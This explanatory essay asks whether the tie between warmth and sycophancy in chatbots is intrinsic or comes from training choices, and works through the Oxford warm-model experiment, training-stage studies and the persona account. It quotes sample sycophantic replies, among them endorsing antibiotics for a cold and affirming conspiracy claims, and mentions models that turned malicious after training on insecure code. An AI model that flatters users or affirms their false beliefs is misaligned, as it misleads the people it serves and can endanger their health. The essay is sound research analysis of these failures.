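# Is the link between warmth and sycophancy in language models intrinsic or a product of training choices?

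## What warmth, sycophancy and a link between them mean

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a large amount of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Companies turn it into a chatbot by training it further to answer questions and follow instructions, and many also want it to sound friendly. According to *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), OpenAI trains its models to be "empathetic" and "engaging", Anthropic wants its models to keep a "warm relationship" with users, and Replika and Character.ai design their products for friendship and romance. Chatbots also tend to agree with people when they should not, which researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew a model update for this reason in 2025 (cited in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues,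 2026).

Ibrahim and colleagues at Oxford trained five models to sound warmer and found that the warm versions made more mistakes and agreed with users' false beliefs more often. Why this happens is in dispute. People who write warmly may also avoid contradicting each other, so that a model learns both habits, or the people who rate chatbots' replies may reward the combination. The effect may also come from the particular conversations, rewriting instructions and scoring rules that researchers and developers used. Testing these explanations against each other requires definitions of warmth and sycophancy that do not assume an answer.

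### Manner and content

Ibrahim and colleagues define a model's warmth as the degree to which its outputs lead users to infer positive intent. They take the idea from the stereotype content model, a theory in social psychology that treats warmth, or whether someone seems to intend help or harm, as one of the main dimensions on which people judge each other. Users can infer positive intent from expressions of empathy, an informal style or frequent use of "we". The definition does not cover what goes on inside the model.

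A reply is sycophantic when its content agrees with or validates a user although the facts or the situation call for correction. *THESIS-MoE* (2026), a study of how to suppress sycophancy, defines it as a change of answer caused by the user's stated belief, so agreement does not count if the model would have given the same answer anyway. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, require that the user give some cue, such as a belief or a flattering view of themselves, that the reply shift towards that cue, and that the shift reduce accuracy, scrutiny or due correction. Warmth and empathy do not meet the last condition by themselves.

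Sycophancy can be factual or social. In factual sycophancy, the model endorses a false claim, which researchers can check against a known answer. In social sycophancy, it validates a person's conduct, feelings or self-image when an honest adviser would not. There is usually no known answer to check this against, so researchers need a substitute. One common test takes posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, keeps those in which the forum judged the poster to be in the wrong, and counts how often a model excuses the poster. Validation of feelings is hard to judge, because telling someone that their grief makes sense is ordinary kindness, while telling them that it justified what they did next may not be.

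Suppose someone writes to a chatbot, "I've had a miserable week with this cold. Antibiotics kill viruses, so I'm taking my sister's leftover ones." The chatbot could reply in four ways.

| | Corrective | Sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | "I'm so sorry, a week of that wears anyone down. Please leave your sister's tablets alone, though. Antibiotics work on bacteria, and a virus causes a cold." | "You poor thing, what a week. Yes, antibiotics will see that virus off, and I'm so glad you have some to hand." |
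| Cold | "Antibiotics do not kill viruses. Colds are viral. Do not take them." | "Correct. Antibiotics kill viruses. Take them as the label directs." |

The cold sycophantic reply does the same damage as the warm one, but it is easy to overlook because in everyday English a sycophant is a flatterer. A single reply can also show one sort of sycophancy without the other. If the user had also said that they shouted at their sister for objecting, a chatbot might correct the mistake about the medicine and still assure them that the shouting was fair.

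### Where in training a model could learn the link

Developers build a chatbot in stages, and the link between warmth and sycophancy could enter at any of them.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict a huge quantity of mostly human-written text. The result is called a base model, which has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. If friendly letters and messages contradict their readers less often than textbooks do, a model that predicts friendly text well will also predict agreement.

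Developers next fine-tune the model on a smaller set of prompts paired with suitable responses. If these responses are kind but never tell users they are mistaken, the model gets no examples of the warm corrective reply in the table.

Developers then usually collect preference data by having people compare two or more responses and choose the one they like better. A common method is to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict from these choices how much people will like a response, and then train the chatbot to produce responses that score well. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains mathematically how this process, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), can increase sycophancy. The training shifts a model towards the high-scoring part of what it already produces, so sycophancy rises if sycophantic responses are more common in that part than in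 its output as a whole. A particular bias in the people who label the data predicts when the reward model will favour agreement over correctness.

Reinforcement learning scores a model's responses and strengthens whatever scores well. The scores do not have to reflect human preferences. They can come from a judge model (a language model that grades another's responses) or from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is correct. If a developer scores only friendliness, the model can learn to seem friendly by agreeing with users.

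Last, a developer can write a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's message. This doesn't change the model itself, so if just telling a model to be warm makes it more sycophantic, some earlier stage must already have linked warmth and sycophancy.

Studies that measure sycophancy after each of these stages disagree about when it appears. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy tests on three open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage. After fine-tuning on examples, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they would show after preference training, which raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test. Fine-tuning raised scores on the test of social sycophancy from 41–53% in the base models to 75–84%. But on a test in which the user argues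 against a correct answer, the base models gave way more often than the fine-tuned ones did.

That last result seems to conflict with *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), which examined 13 models from five families. Every base model already leaned towards a claim that appeared in the prompt, but base models mostly kept their answers when the user merely objected. Models began giving way to bare objections with later training. Differences in method probably explain much of the conflict. Yang and colleagues used rebuttals that escalated to reasons and citations, and a judge model to grade free-form answers, whereas Yao and colleagues sent a plain "Are you sure?" and read the answer off multiple-choice letters. Neither team varied or measured warmth, so their results show when sycophancy appears in training, but not when its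 link to warmth does.

### Four senses of "intrinsic"

The link between warmth and sycophancy is not intrinsic in the sense of being true by definition, since the table of replies includes one that is both warm and corrective. But measurements of the two can still overlap. Ibrahim and colleagues made responses warmer with instructions that include "validating their feelings", and tests of social sycophancy count emotional validation. The 2025 preprint of their study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, includes the full instructions. Two of the eight items in the scale that Rehani and colleagues built are about whether the chatbot seemed enthusiastic or excited to engage, so a chatbot can raise its sycophancy score by manner alone. Warmth scores can also count agreement. Ibrahim and colleagues scored warmth by how much likelier a text is, according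 to an older language model, after words such as "My friend said" than after "The stranger said". Friends may well agree more than strangers do, in which case the score will count some agreement as warmth. This overlap affects factual tests with a known answer least.

A more substantial claim, and the hypothesis Ibrahim and colleagues started from, is that models learn the link from patterns in human text. People soften hard truths and tell white lies to protect relationships, so warm wording should often appear alongside accommodation in what they write, and models could learn the link without anyone making a mistake.

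The link might instead come from how people in general judge replies. If raters everywhere like a warm reply enough to forgive its errors, any method that learns from their choices will make models both warmer and more sycophantic. Experiments are needed to establish how people actually judge flattering replies.

The strongest claim is that nobody can remove the link without loss, so training a model to correct people must make it colder or worse at something else. Neither of the two previous claims implies this. A few thousand good counterexamples may be enough to remove a habit learned from human text, just as models learn to avoid spelling mistakes that are common in their training data.

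The view opposed to all of these is that the link comes from particular data and reward choices. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that much of the harm blamed on warmth comes from distribution shift, meaning a mismatch between the conversations used for fine-tuning and the tasks used for testing. Yang and colleagues, writing about sycophancy alone, also suspect that it comes more from developers' choice of training data than from users' preferences.

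Apart from the claim about definitions, all of these positions are about training. A language model has no warmth or sycophancy before training, so the useful question is whether the link recurs under any ordinary training, that is, training on broad human text followed by the usual work of making a friendly assistant, with no special attention to this problem. The link can usefully be called intrinsic if it appears across different datasets, developers and ways of adding warmth, but not if it comes and goes with changes that a developer might make for unrelated reasons. Ibrahim and colleagues claim something close to an intrinsic link when they write that warmth and accuracy "may not be independent by default", though they add that other methods of inducing warmth might not have the same effect.

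### The sycophancy-specific gap

A warm model that makes more mistakes is not necessarily more sycophantic. Training may simply have damaged it. To separate the two, researchers put each question to the original model and to the warm model, once plainly and once with a false belief attached. In the preprint by the Oxford team the plain version opens with a remark about having talked to some friends, and the other version adds that the user told them the answer was such-and-such, where such-and-such is wrong. This gives four error rates:

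- WF: the warm model, when the user states a false belief
- OF: the original model, when the user states a false belief
- WN: the warm model, when the user states none
- ON: the original model, when the user states none

The sycophancy-specific gap, G, is then

G = (WF − OF) − (WN − ON)

The first bracket is the warm model's extra errors when there is a false belief to agree with, and the second is its extra errors when there is none. Rearranged as (WF − WN) − (OF − ON), G is how much more a false belief raises the warm model's error rate than the original model's. General damage makes the second bracket about as large as the first, so G is near zero. In the preprint, the brackets are 10.98 and 7.60 percentage points, so G is 3.38 points. The original model in the formula can also be replaced by a control model trained in the same way except for the feature under study. If the control is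 trained on the same conversations in their original tone, G measures what the warm rewriting adds.

One weakness of G is that it depends on whether errors are compared in percentage points or in odds. If warmth raises errors from 10% to 20% on plain questions and from 40% to 60% when the user states a false belief, G is 10 points. But warmth multiplies the odds of an error by 2.25 in both cases, so a comparison of odds would show no extra effect when the user states a false belief. G also requires questions with a right answer, so it covers only factual sycophancy.

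Fine-tuning that leaves a model less sure of its facts could also produce a positive G, even if the model gives the user's opinion no more weight than before. Yao and colleagues measure how far a model's own answer leads the wrong one, as a difference of log-probabilities, and how much of that lead the user's claim removes, which they call the push. The wrong answer wins only if the push is at least as large as the lead. A model that gives its own answer a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.3 has a lead of about 0.7, so a push of 1 changes its answer. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.05, the lead is about 2.9 and the same push doesn't change the answer.

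Factual sycophancy may not depend on the claim coming from the user, either. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) tests this by setting a user against an outside source, each backing a different wrong answer. The paper's reasoning is that if other sources sway a model just as much, part of factual sycophancy is a general tendency to accept whatever the prompt contains. Subtracting the original model's errors removes this tendency from G only if warmth training leaves it unchanged.

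### What each explanation predicts

Different kinds of evidence test different parts of the question. If a link already exists in a base model, it cannot have come from preference data. Cold controls, trained on the same conversations rewritten in a direct and emotionally neutral style, test whether fine-tuning itself does the harm. But the Oxford team's cold controls started from finished assistants that had already been through the later stages of training, so they cannot be used to determine whether the link comes from human text or human preferences. No-tone controls, trained on the same conversations without rewriting, are a better test of distribution shift, because a cold rewriting also changes the style and may happen to suit short factual questions. Comparisons between chatbots cover real products, but these differ in much besides warmth. Joint training, which rewards or demonstrates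 warmth and accuracy together, is the only direct test of the claim that the link cannot be removed without loss.

| Evidence | Learned from human text | Favoured by people's judgements | Impossible to remove without loss | Particular data and reward choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | Warm wording already goes with agreement | Little or no link until preference data come in | A link, whenever the model can produce both | No steady link |
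| Cold controls | Warm model has a positive G; cold model has none | The same, if the starting model has had preference training | The same, on every dataset | Result shifts with the rewriting instructions and the tests |
| No-tone controls | Warm model has a positive G even against the no-tone model | The same, if the starting model has had preference training | The same, on every dataset | No-tone model does about as badly as the warm one |
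| Comparisons between chatbots | Warmer chatbots agree more, whoever built them | Warmer chatbots agree more, above all where developers lean on user ratings | No chatbot is both very warm and rarely sycophantic | Weak or uneven relation that follows the developer |
| Joint training for warmth and accuracy | Works, given enough examples of warm disagreement | Works if the reward scores correctness separately from what people like | Fails: warmth falls, sycophancy stays or another ability suffers | Works with modest changes to data or reward |

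## The Oxford experiment that made five models warmer

Most of the dispute over the link concerns how to interpret one experiment. Ibrahim and colleagues took five finished chatbots, trained each further on friendly replies, and compared each with its original version on questions with known answers.

### Making the warm models

The training data came from ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 conversations that ChatGPT users donated. Ibrahim and colleagues filtered out indecent material and sorted the rest by type (factual questions, creative writing, technical help, advice, refusals and everything else). They then sampled equally from each type, which gave them 1,617 conversations with 3,667 replies. An unbalanced sample might have produced a model that was warm only when writing stories, or one that no longer refused harmful requests.

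GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then rewrote every reply in a warmer style. The researchers told it to keep the meaning, content and factual accuracy unchanged, but also to offer reassurance and validation, which might itself teach the models some agreement. They compared 50 rewritten replies with the originals, which is enough to catch frequent changes of content but could miss rare ones. If GPT-4o had altered the content of 2% of replies, a sample of 50 would include none of them about a third of the time.

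The five models were Meta's Llama 3.1 in two sizes (8 billion and 70 billion parameters, the values that training adjusts), Mistral-Small, a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and GPT-4o. Ibrahim and colleagues trained each model on the rewritten conversations for ten passes. Warmth scores rose steeply over the first two passes and then levelled off, so the researchers tested the versions saved after the second. Human raters also found these versions' replies warmer than the originals'.

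### Testing them

The questions came from four existing tests. TriviaQA covers general knowledge, and TruthfulQA has questions that people may get wrong because of common misconceptions. MASK Disinformation is about conspiracy theories and similar false claims. MedQA has medical exam questions, which the researchers reworded so that a user seemed to be asking about a relative. They used 500 questions from each test except MASK Disinformation, which has only 125.

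Each question appeared in nine contexts. It was asked either alone or with a remark that expressed an emotion (happiness, sadness or anger), conveyed an attitude toward the chatbot (closeness, admiration or superiority), or mentioned high or low stakes. A sad user might say, "I'm feeling down about everything lately. Nothing seems to be going right." Every context came with and without a false belief, which makes 18 conditions. The main analysis covered more than 400,000 answers.

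GPT-4o marked the answers leniently, counting an answer as correct if any part of it matched the right answer, and as incorrect only if it gave the listed wrong answer or contradicted the right one. Two of the researchers marked 235 answers by the same rules. They agreed with each other on 96% of the answers, and GPT-4o agreed with one researcher on 90% and with the other on 86%.

The handling of refusals may have biased the comparison. Ibrahim and colleagues dropped every question that a model declined to answer, except on the disinformation test, where a refusal counted as correct. The 2025 preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* reports that the original Llama-70B declined 633 of about 14,000 medical prompts and the warm version declined 50. For Llama-8B, the figures were 708 and 56. If the original models tended to decline the hard questions,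 their scores came from an easier set. But even if every dropped answer would have been wrong, this could account for only about five points of error on one test in two models. The other three models declined about as many medical questions after warmth training as before, or slightly more.

### How much accuracy the models lost

The original models gave wrong answers to between 4% and 35% of questions, depending on the test. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on the disinformation test and 4.9 on TriviaQA. A regression controlling for model and test estimates an average increase of 7.43 points. The relative increase was about 60%, and was largest on the disinformation test, where the original models were rarely wrong. In a plain-language summary of the study, Ibrahim and colleagues describe a warm model that, when asked whether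 coughing prevents a heart attack, called it "fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief".

The gap between warm and original models also depended on what the user disclosed. It grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and shrank to 5.24 when the user expressed admiration for the chatbot. Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference.

The figure for sadness combines opposite results from different models. In the preprint's breakdown by model, sadness raised the gap from 10 points to 21 for Qwen-32B, from 5 to 11 for Llama-70B, and from almost nothing to 13 for Llama-8B. But the gap fell from 15 points to 9 for Mistral-Small and from 4 to 2 for GPT-4o. Three of the five models acquired a tendency to become less accurate with unhappy users, so this is not a general consequence of the training.

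When the user stated a false belief, the warm models made about 11 points more errors than the originals. When the user also expressed an emotion, the gap was 12.1 points.

### The figures in the abstract

Ibrahim and colleagues write in their abstract that warm models had error rates 10 to 30 points higher, but the average gap on each of the four tests is below 10. The range fits the worse combinations of model and condition, so it overstates the typical effect of warmth. Averaged over the four tests, the gaps in the preprint run from 0.25 points, for Llama-8B on plain questions, to 27.5, for Qwen-32B with a sad user who states a false belief. About a third of the 90 combinations reach 10 points, and nearly all of those involve Qwen-32B or Mistral-Small. GPT-4o's gaps lie between about 2 and 8 points.

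Some of the publicity also confused the units. Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) wrote of "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes" in the press release *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, whereas the University of Oxford's news page of the same name (2026), which is based on the release, uses percentage points. For a model that gets 10% of questions wrong, 30 per cent more mistakes means an error rate of 13%, while an increase of 30 percentage points means 40%.

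The claim that warm models are "about 40% more likely" to affirm false beliefs describes a relative increase. Averaged over all the conditions with a false belief, the preprint's error rates are about 24% for the original models and 35% for the warm ones, a rise of a little over 40%. In the conditions without a false belief, the averages are about 19% and 27%, a rise of 37%. The 40% figure therefore doesn't measure sycophancy alone, because the warm models' error rate rose by almost the same proportion when nobody had suggested a wrong answer.

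### Two simpler explanations

Fine-tuning can damage a model's general abilities, so Ibrahim and colleagues tested the models on three standard benchmarks. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, GSM8K consists of mathematical word problems, and AdvBench measures how often a model refuses harmful requests. The warm models scored about as well as the originals on all three, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. On the same test, GPT-4o lost 2 points and Qwen-32B gained 1.

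Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warmth training leaves general capabilities largely intact and changes how a model trades accuracy against other aims in open conversation. That is plausible, but the benchmarks differ from the main tests in format. A model picking one of four letters or solving a math problem has little room to be friendly. The researchers also ran these two benchmarks with much less randomness in word choice. The results are good evidence that most of the models kept their knowledge, but weaker evidence about why they used it less well in conversation.

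The other explanation is that warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877 for original replies, and under the lenient marking rule a longer reply has more chances to include the right answer. Each additional 100 characters was associated with 0.32 points less error. Adjusting for length reduced the average effect of warmth only slightly, from 7.43 points to 6.99.

A third check, in which the researchers trained models on the same conversations in a cold style, also pointed to warmth as the cause.

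### How much of the damage is agreement

The study's methods section defines sycophancy as the change in a model's errors when the user adds a false belief. The 11-point figure compares warm and original models only where a false belief is present, so it does not meet this definition. The sycophancy-specific gap, G, meets it by subtracting the warm models' extra errors without a false belief from their extra errors with one.

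In the preprint's regression on about 440,000 answers, G is 10.98 − 7.60 = 3.38 percentage points.

The 11-point figure in the Nature article matches the first number. Its estimate of 7.43 points is close to the second, though it covers only questions that don't mention feelings, relationships or stakes.

About 70% of the extra errors that warm models made when the user stated a false belief therefore match a loss of accuracy that also occurs when the user states no belief. Only about 30% are specific to false beliefs. That smaller part is probably not an artefact of measuring in percentage points, because an additional effect remains when the comparison uses odds. On the averages above, warmth training multiplied the odds of an error by about 1.5 when the user stated no belief and by about 1.65 when the user stated a false one.

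Averaging the preprint's results for each model over the nine contexts, and rounding to whole points, gives the following:

| Model | Extra errors, no false belief | Extra errors, false belief stated | Gap (G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Llama-70B | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Mistral-Small | 12 | 14 | 2 |
| Qwen-32B | 11 | 17 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 7 | 4 |

The gap is positive for all five models, which supports a real link, but its size varies widely and does not consistently increase with the loss of accuracy on ordinary questions. Mistral-Small lost the most accuracy on those questions and has one of the smallest gaps. GPT-4o lost the least, and more than half of the extra errors it makes when the prompt includes a false belief are due to that belief.

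The gap also depends on what else the user says. On plain questions it averages only 1.8 points, and it is slightly negative for Llama-70B and Mistral-Small. With a sad user it is 3.4 points, about the same as the overall average, so sadness seems to lower warm models' accuracy in general more than it makes them adopt the user's mistake. The gap is larger when the user expresses closeness to the chatbot (4.8 points) or admiration for it (5.3), although warm models otherwise lost the least accuracy with admiring users. These differences between averages are small and have no significance tests, but they are what one would expect if warm models had learned not to contradict people who like them.

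G could underestimate agreement, because a question can invite a false answer even if the user expresses no view, and a model trained to be accommodating may go along with it. The press release by Rocher and colleagues gives one example with a stated view and one without. One user said they thought Hitler had escaped to Argentina, and the warm model replied that many people believe so and that declassified documents support the idea. Another user asked whether the Apollo moon landings were authentic, and the warm model answered that there were "lots of differing opinions". The second reply counts towards the 7.60 points of general damage, although it looks much like reluctance to contradict someone. This explanation is less convincing for TriviaQA, because few of its questions hint at a falsehood and the error rate still rose by 4.9 points.

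The 3.38-point estimate could also be too high, since fine-tuning may have made the models less sure of their facts and so easier to sway. The study does not measure the models' confidence, so it cannot show how much of the estimate comes from this.

### Asking for warmth instead of training it

Ibrahim and colleagues also gave original models a system prompt containing the warmth instructions from the rewriting stage, without further training. They describe the resulting loss of accuracy as similar to that from fine-tuning but smaller and less consistent. When the user's message included a false belief, accuracy fell by up to 14 points for Qwen-32B and 12 for Llama-70B.

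In the preprint's averages over the four tests, Llama-70B became slightly more accurate in all nine contexts when the user stated no false belief, by a mean of 2.3 points. When the user did state one, its accuracy was about the same as before overall, though it fell by up to 3.7 points if the user was sad or angry or the stakes were high. Qwen-32B got worse in every context, by 3.2 points without a false belief and 9.5 with one. Shi and colleagues likewise found that a warm prompt can raise a model's score on one kind of task and halve it on another.

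Working out G from the same averages gives a less expected result:

| Model | G after fine-tuning | G with a system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Qwen-32B | 6.4 | 6.3 |

The prompt did much less general damage than fine-tuning, but the damage specific to agreement was as large or larger. Since a prompt does not alter the model, these two models must have associated being a warm friend with going along with the user's beliefs before any training on the 3,667 rewritten replies. With only two models and one prompt, this is suggestive at best, and part of the effect may come from the prompt's request to validate users' feelings. Still, it is some of the study's better evidence that the link predates warmth training. It also suggests that much of the general loss of accuracy comes from the fine-tuning.

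### The causes that the researchers suggest

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the link may come from human writing or from raters who reward warmth over correctness, but they do not choose between the two. They suggest that in either case, fine-tuning a model to be warm would amplify an existing pattern.

The experiment cannot separate these causes because all five models were already trained as chatbots. Testing a base model made warm without preference training would have been more informative.

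Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that other ways of making a model warm might not have these effects, that commercial developers may use more sophisticated training, and that people may rarely send messages combining a personal disclosure, an emotion and a factual question. But the real effects could also be worse, because they trained the models on general conversations, not the intimate ones that companion apps might use, and tested only questions with clear answers.

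They nevertheless think the trade-off is not an artefact of their method, because it appeared in models of very different sizes and with both fine-tuning and system prompts. Five chatbots from four developers all lost accuracy, which is good evidence for this view. The similar results from fine-tuning and system prompts are weaker evidence, because the system prompt reused the warmth instructions that had produced the training data. If those instructions tend to elicit agreement with users as well as friendliness, they would do so under both methods.

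## The case that the link comes from human writing

Ibrahim and colleagues expected warmth training to reduce accuracy because they suspected that warm phrasing and accommodation already go together in human writing. Research on how people talk makes this plausible. People avoid direct contradiction when it might make someone feel disrespected, and they find it harder to be blunt with a struggling friend or a boss.

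This view is attractive mainly because it explains why the effect is so widespread. The developers of the five Oxford models presumably used different fine-tuning data and reward schemes, but they all pretrained on large amounts of human text. The view also fits the finding that two models agreed with users more when a system prompt asked for warmth. But developers have other things in common, including raters who like pleasant answers, so we can't identify the cause from the spread of the effect alone.

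### From a way of talking to a kind of person

The simplest mechanism is that each word of a model's reply depends on the words before it. If people who open with "Ah, I'm so sorry to hear that" rarely go on to say that the other person is wrong, a model that opens that way will rarely do so either.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a more ambitious account, in which the model infers a whole character. To predict a novel or a forum thread well, a model has to predict what particular people would say, so pretraining teaches it to simulate many different characters. Given a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", a base model can already play the Assistant, and fine-tuning then adjusts what that character is like. On this account, a training example should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that reply to that message.

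The evidence comes from experiments in which narrow training had unexpectedly broad effects. Models trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests went on to express a desire to harm people. In the case most like warmth training, a model trained to use archaic names for birds also stated that the United States has 38 states. Marks and colleagues' explanation is that someone who uses those names probably lives in the nineteenth century. Training on warm wording would have to change a model's factual claims in the same way to make it agree with false beliefs.

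Another experiment suggests that the broader change in behavior comes from the character the model infers from its training data. When the user's message asked for insecure code, training on the same code no longer made the model broadly malicious, because writing bad code on request is weak evidence of bad character. The Oxford result could easily be tested in a similar way. If every user message in the training data asked for a warm reply, the warmth would be weaker evidence about the Assistant's character, and the trained model should be less sycophantic than the Oxford models on prompts that don't ask for warmth.

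A small calculation with invented numbers shows how the inference could work for warmth. Suppose a model has learned about three kinds of speaker.

| Speaker | Initial probability | Chance of a warm reply | Chance of correcting a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry expert | 50% | 10% | 90% |
| Candid friend | 20% | 80% | 90% |
| Placating friend | 30% | 80% | 30% |

At the start, the Assistant corrects a false belief 72% of the time (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3). The model then trains on one warm reply that involves no disagreement. Multiplying each speaker's probability by that speaker's chance of a warm reply, then rescaling to total 100%, gives 11% for the dry expert, 36% for the candid friend and 53% for the placating friend. The rate of correction falls to 58%. After many such replies, the dry expert's probability approaches zero, the two friends remain in their original ratio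 of two to three, and the rate settles at 54%.

The warm replies contained no sycophancy. They ruled out the dry expert but didn't show which friend was speaking, so the model relied on how common each friend is in human writing. This may have happened in the Oxford experiment if few of its 3,667 replies had to contradict anyone.

The calculation also shows how to reverse the effect. If the training reply is warm and corrects a false belief, the candid friend becomes the most likely speaker at 55%, and the rate of correction is 73%, assuming that warmth and correction are independent for each speaker. After many such replies, the rate approaches 90%. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists.

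The link between warmth and sycophancy should also be weaker than the one in the bird experiment, because hardly anyone except nineteenth-century writers uses the bird names in that experiment, while many affectionate people tell their friends when they are wrong.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely their account explains how AI assistants behave. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary of the same work, adds that models may become less like characters as developers do more training after pretraining, as they did on a large scale in 2025.

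The account can also fit almost any result after the fact. The Oxford team told GPT-4o to keep the facts unchanged when it made replies warmer. The person who would write such replies might be a placating friend or, equally, a good family doctor, who is kind and knows a lot of medicine. If we had the doctor in mind, we would predict little loss of accuracy. The account gives a definite prediction about warmth only if we know which kinds of warm people are common in the training text.

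### Role-playing agreeable people

If agreeable characters in human writing tend to go along with others, a model should agree with users more when it plays an agreeable person than when it plays a difficult one. Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai tested this in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) on 13 open models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters. They wrote short descriptions of 275 personas, including a private equity partner who strips the assets of failing manufacturers and a therapist who helps victims of domestic abuse.

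Each model first rated every character on a 40-item questionnaire about agreeableness, one of the Big Five personality traits. It then played each character in reply to 4,950 messages that asked it to agree with an opinion, such as that schools should abolish grades. Replies had to begin by agreeing (scored 1), disagreeing (0), or partly agreeing or disagreeing (0.5).

In nine of the 13 models, more agreeable characters agreed with users more. The correlation ranged from 0.22 in MiniCPM4 8B to 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B. Shah and colleagues also compared the more agreeable half of the characters with the less agreeable half. They report a mean effect size of d = 0.757 for the nine models, where d is the difference between the two halves divided by the typical spread within them, but the individual values in their results average about 0.80. Their abstract gives an effect as large as 2.33, for SmolLM3,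 but the body of the paper gives 0.46 for that model and 1.28 for the largest effect.

Even the correct effect sizes give an exaggerated impression, because the spread was small. The actual scores for some of the models are as follows:

| Model | No character | Less agreeable half | More agreeable half | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
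| Mistral 7B | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.57 | −0.20 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.40 | −0.48 |

In all nine models with a positive relation, even the more agreeable half of the characters agreed with users less than the model did with no assigned character. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.36 by default and 0.09 when playing an agreeable person. Shah and colleagues suggest that a definite character anchors the model's behaviour. If so, the default Assistant is more accommodating than the kind people the model can imitate, and something other than human writing probably made it so. But the characters may instead have agreed less because they had opinions of their own, while the default Assistant had none that could conflict with the user's.

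The relation was negative in GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, with a correlation of −0.475. But the halves differ by only 0.015, so the character hardly mattered in that model, and agreeable characters did not become noticeably more critical. Shah and colleagues suggest that larger models may resist the effect, but GPT-OSS is the only model they tested with more than 8 billion parameters, and two of the smaller models, Gemma 3 1B and Yi 6B, also had negative correlations.

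Part of the positive result follows from what the questionnaire measures. Ten of its 40 items measure cooperation, which Shah and colleagues describe as a preference for avoiding conflict. Someone who is asked "Don't you agree?" avoids conflict by agreeing, so a character who scores highly on these items will agree more almost by definition. The other items measure trust, altruism and sympathy. A correlation based on sympathy alone would be much more informative, but the paper gives correlations only for the combined score.

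A second difficulty is that the prompts express debatable opinions. A private equity partner may reject a complaint about inequality because of his politics, and a therapist may sincerely agree with it, in which case neither reply is sycophantic.

The study provides some evidence for one half of the proposed mechanism, that models associate a kind character with agreement. The fixed format makes that evidence cleaner, because a reply that opens with "agree" or "disagree" leaves little room for warm phrasing to influence what follows. The study doesn't test the other half, that warm phrasing leads a model to adopt a kind character. All 13 models had already been trained as assistants, so they may have learned the association from preference data rather than from human writing.

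### Sycophancy before assistant training

Base models provide better evidence because they have had no preference training. In 2022, Perez and colleagues reported that large pretrained models already agreed with opinions that a user stated, and that RLHF neither added to this nor removed it. In 2023, Wei and colleagues found sycophancy in Google's PaLM base models with 62 billion or more parameters. It increased with model size and increased further with instruction tuning. But nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, repeated one of the 2022 tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy. Yao and colleagues, who describe these findings, think the dispute continued partly because researchers were measuring different behaviours.

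Yao and colleagues found that how much a base model defers to a claim in the prompt depends on the source. A base model gives more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong, and more to a confident user than to a hesitant one. The researchers made ten comparisons of this kind on four datasets, for five pairs of a base model and the finished model trained from it. The two models in a pair favoured the same side in 196 of the 200 cases, so later training mostly preserved a ranking that was already there.

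However, much of this deference has nothing to do with people. Merely mentioning an option, as in "One of the listed options is B", moved the models at least half as much as a professor's endorsement of it, and in some cases just as much.

Research on how models work internally also suggests that later training builds on mechanisms already in the base model. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Attention heads are the components that carry information from one part of a text to another, and the paper identifies an early group and a late group involved in adopting an answer that the prompt suggests. Seven of the ten strongest early heads and nine of the ten strongest late heads were the same in both versions. The late heads had almost identical effects before and after tuning, but the average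 effect of the ten strongest early heads more than doubled, from 0.051 to 0.116.

Models also form an internal representation of sycophancy early in pretraining. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits, including sycophancy. In OLMo-3-7B, these directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining and still worked for steering the finished assistant. This fits the idea that models learn about kinds of people from text, which the persona account requires. It does not establish that the model also learned to connect sycophancy with warmth, which could be tested separately by comparing the directions for the two traits.

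The largest study of training stages, Huang and Cai's *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), complicates this case. They examined 741 saved versions of 30 models, 504 of them from pretraining. They gave each model a short moral story, wrote the assistant's verdict themselves, and then had the user either express an opposing opinion or make a neutral remark. They measured how much the model yields to the opinion by comparing how often it abandoned the verdict after each kind of reply.

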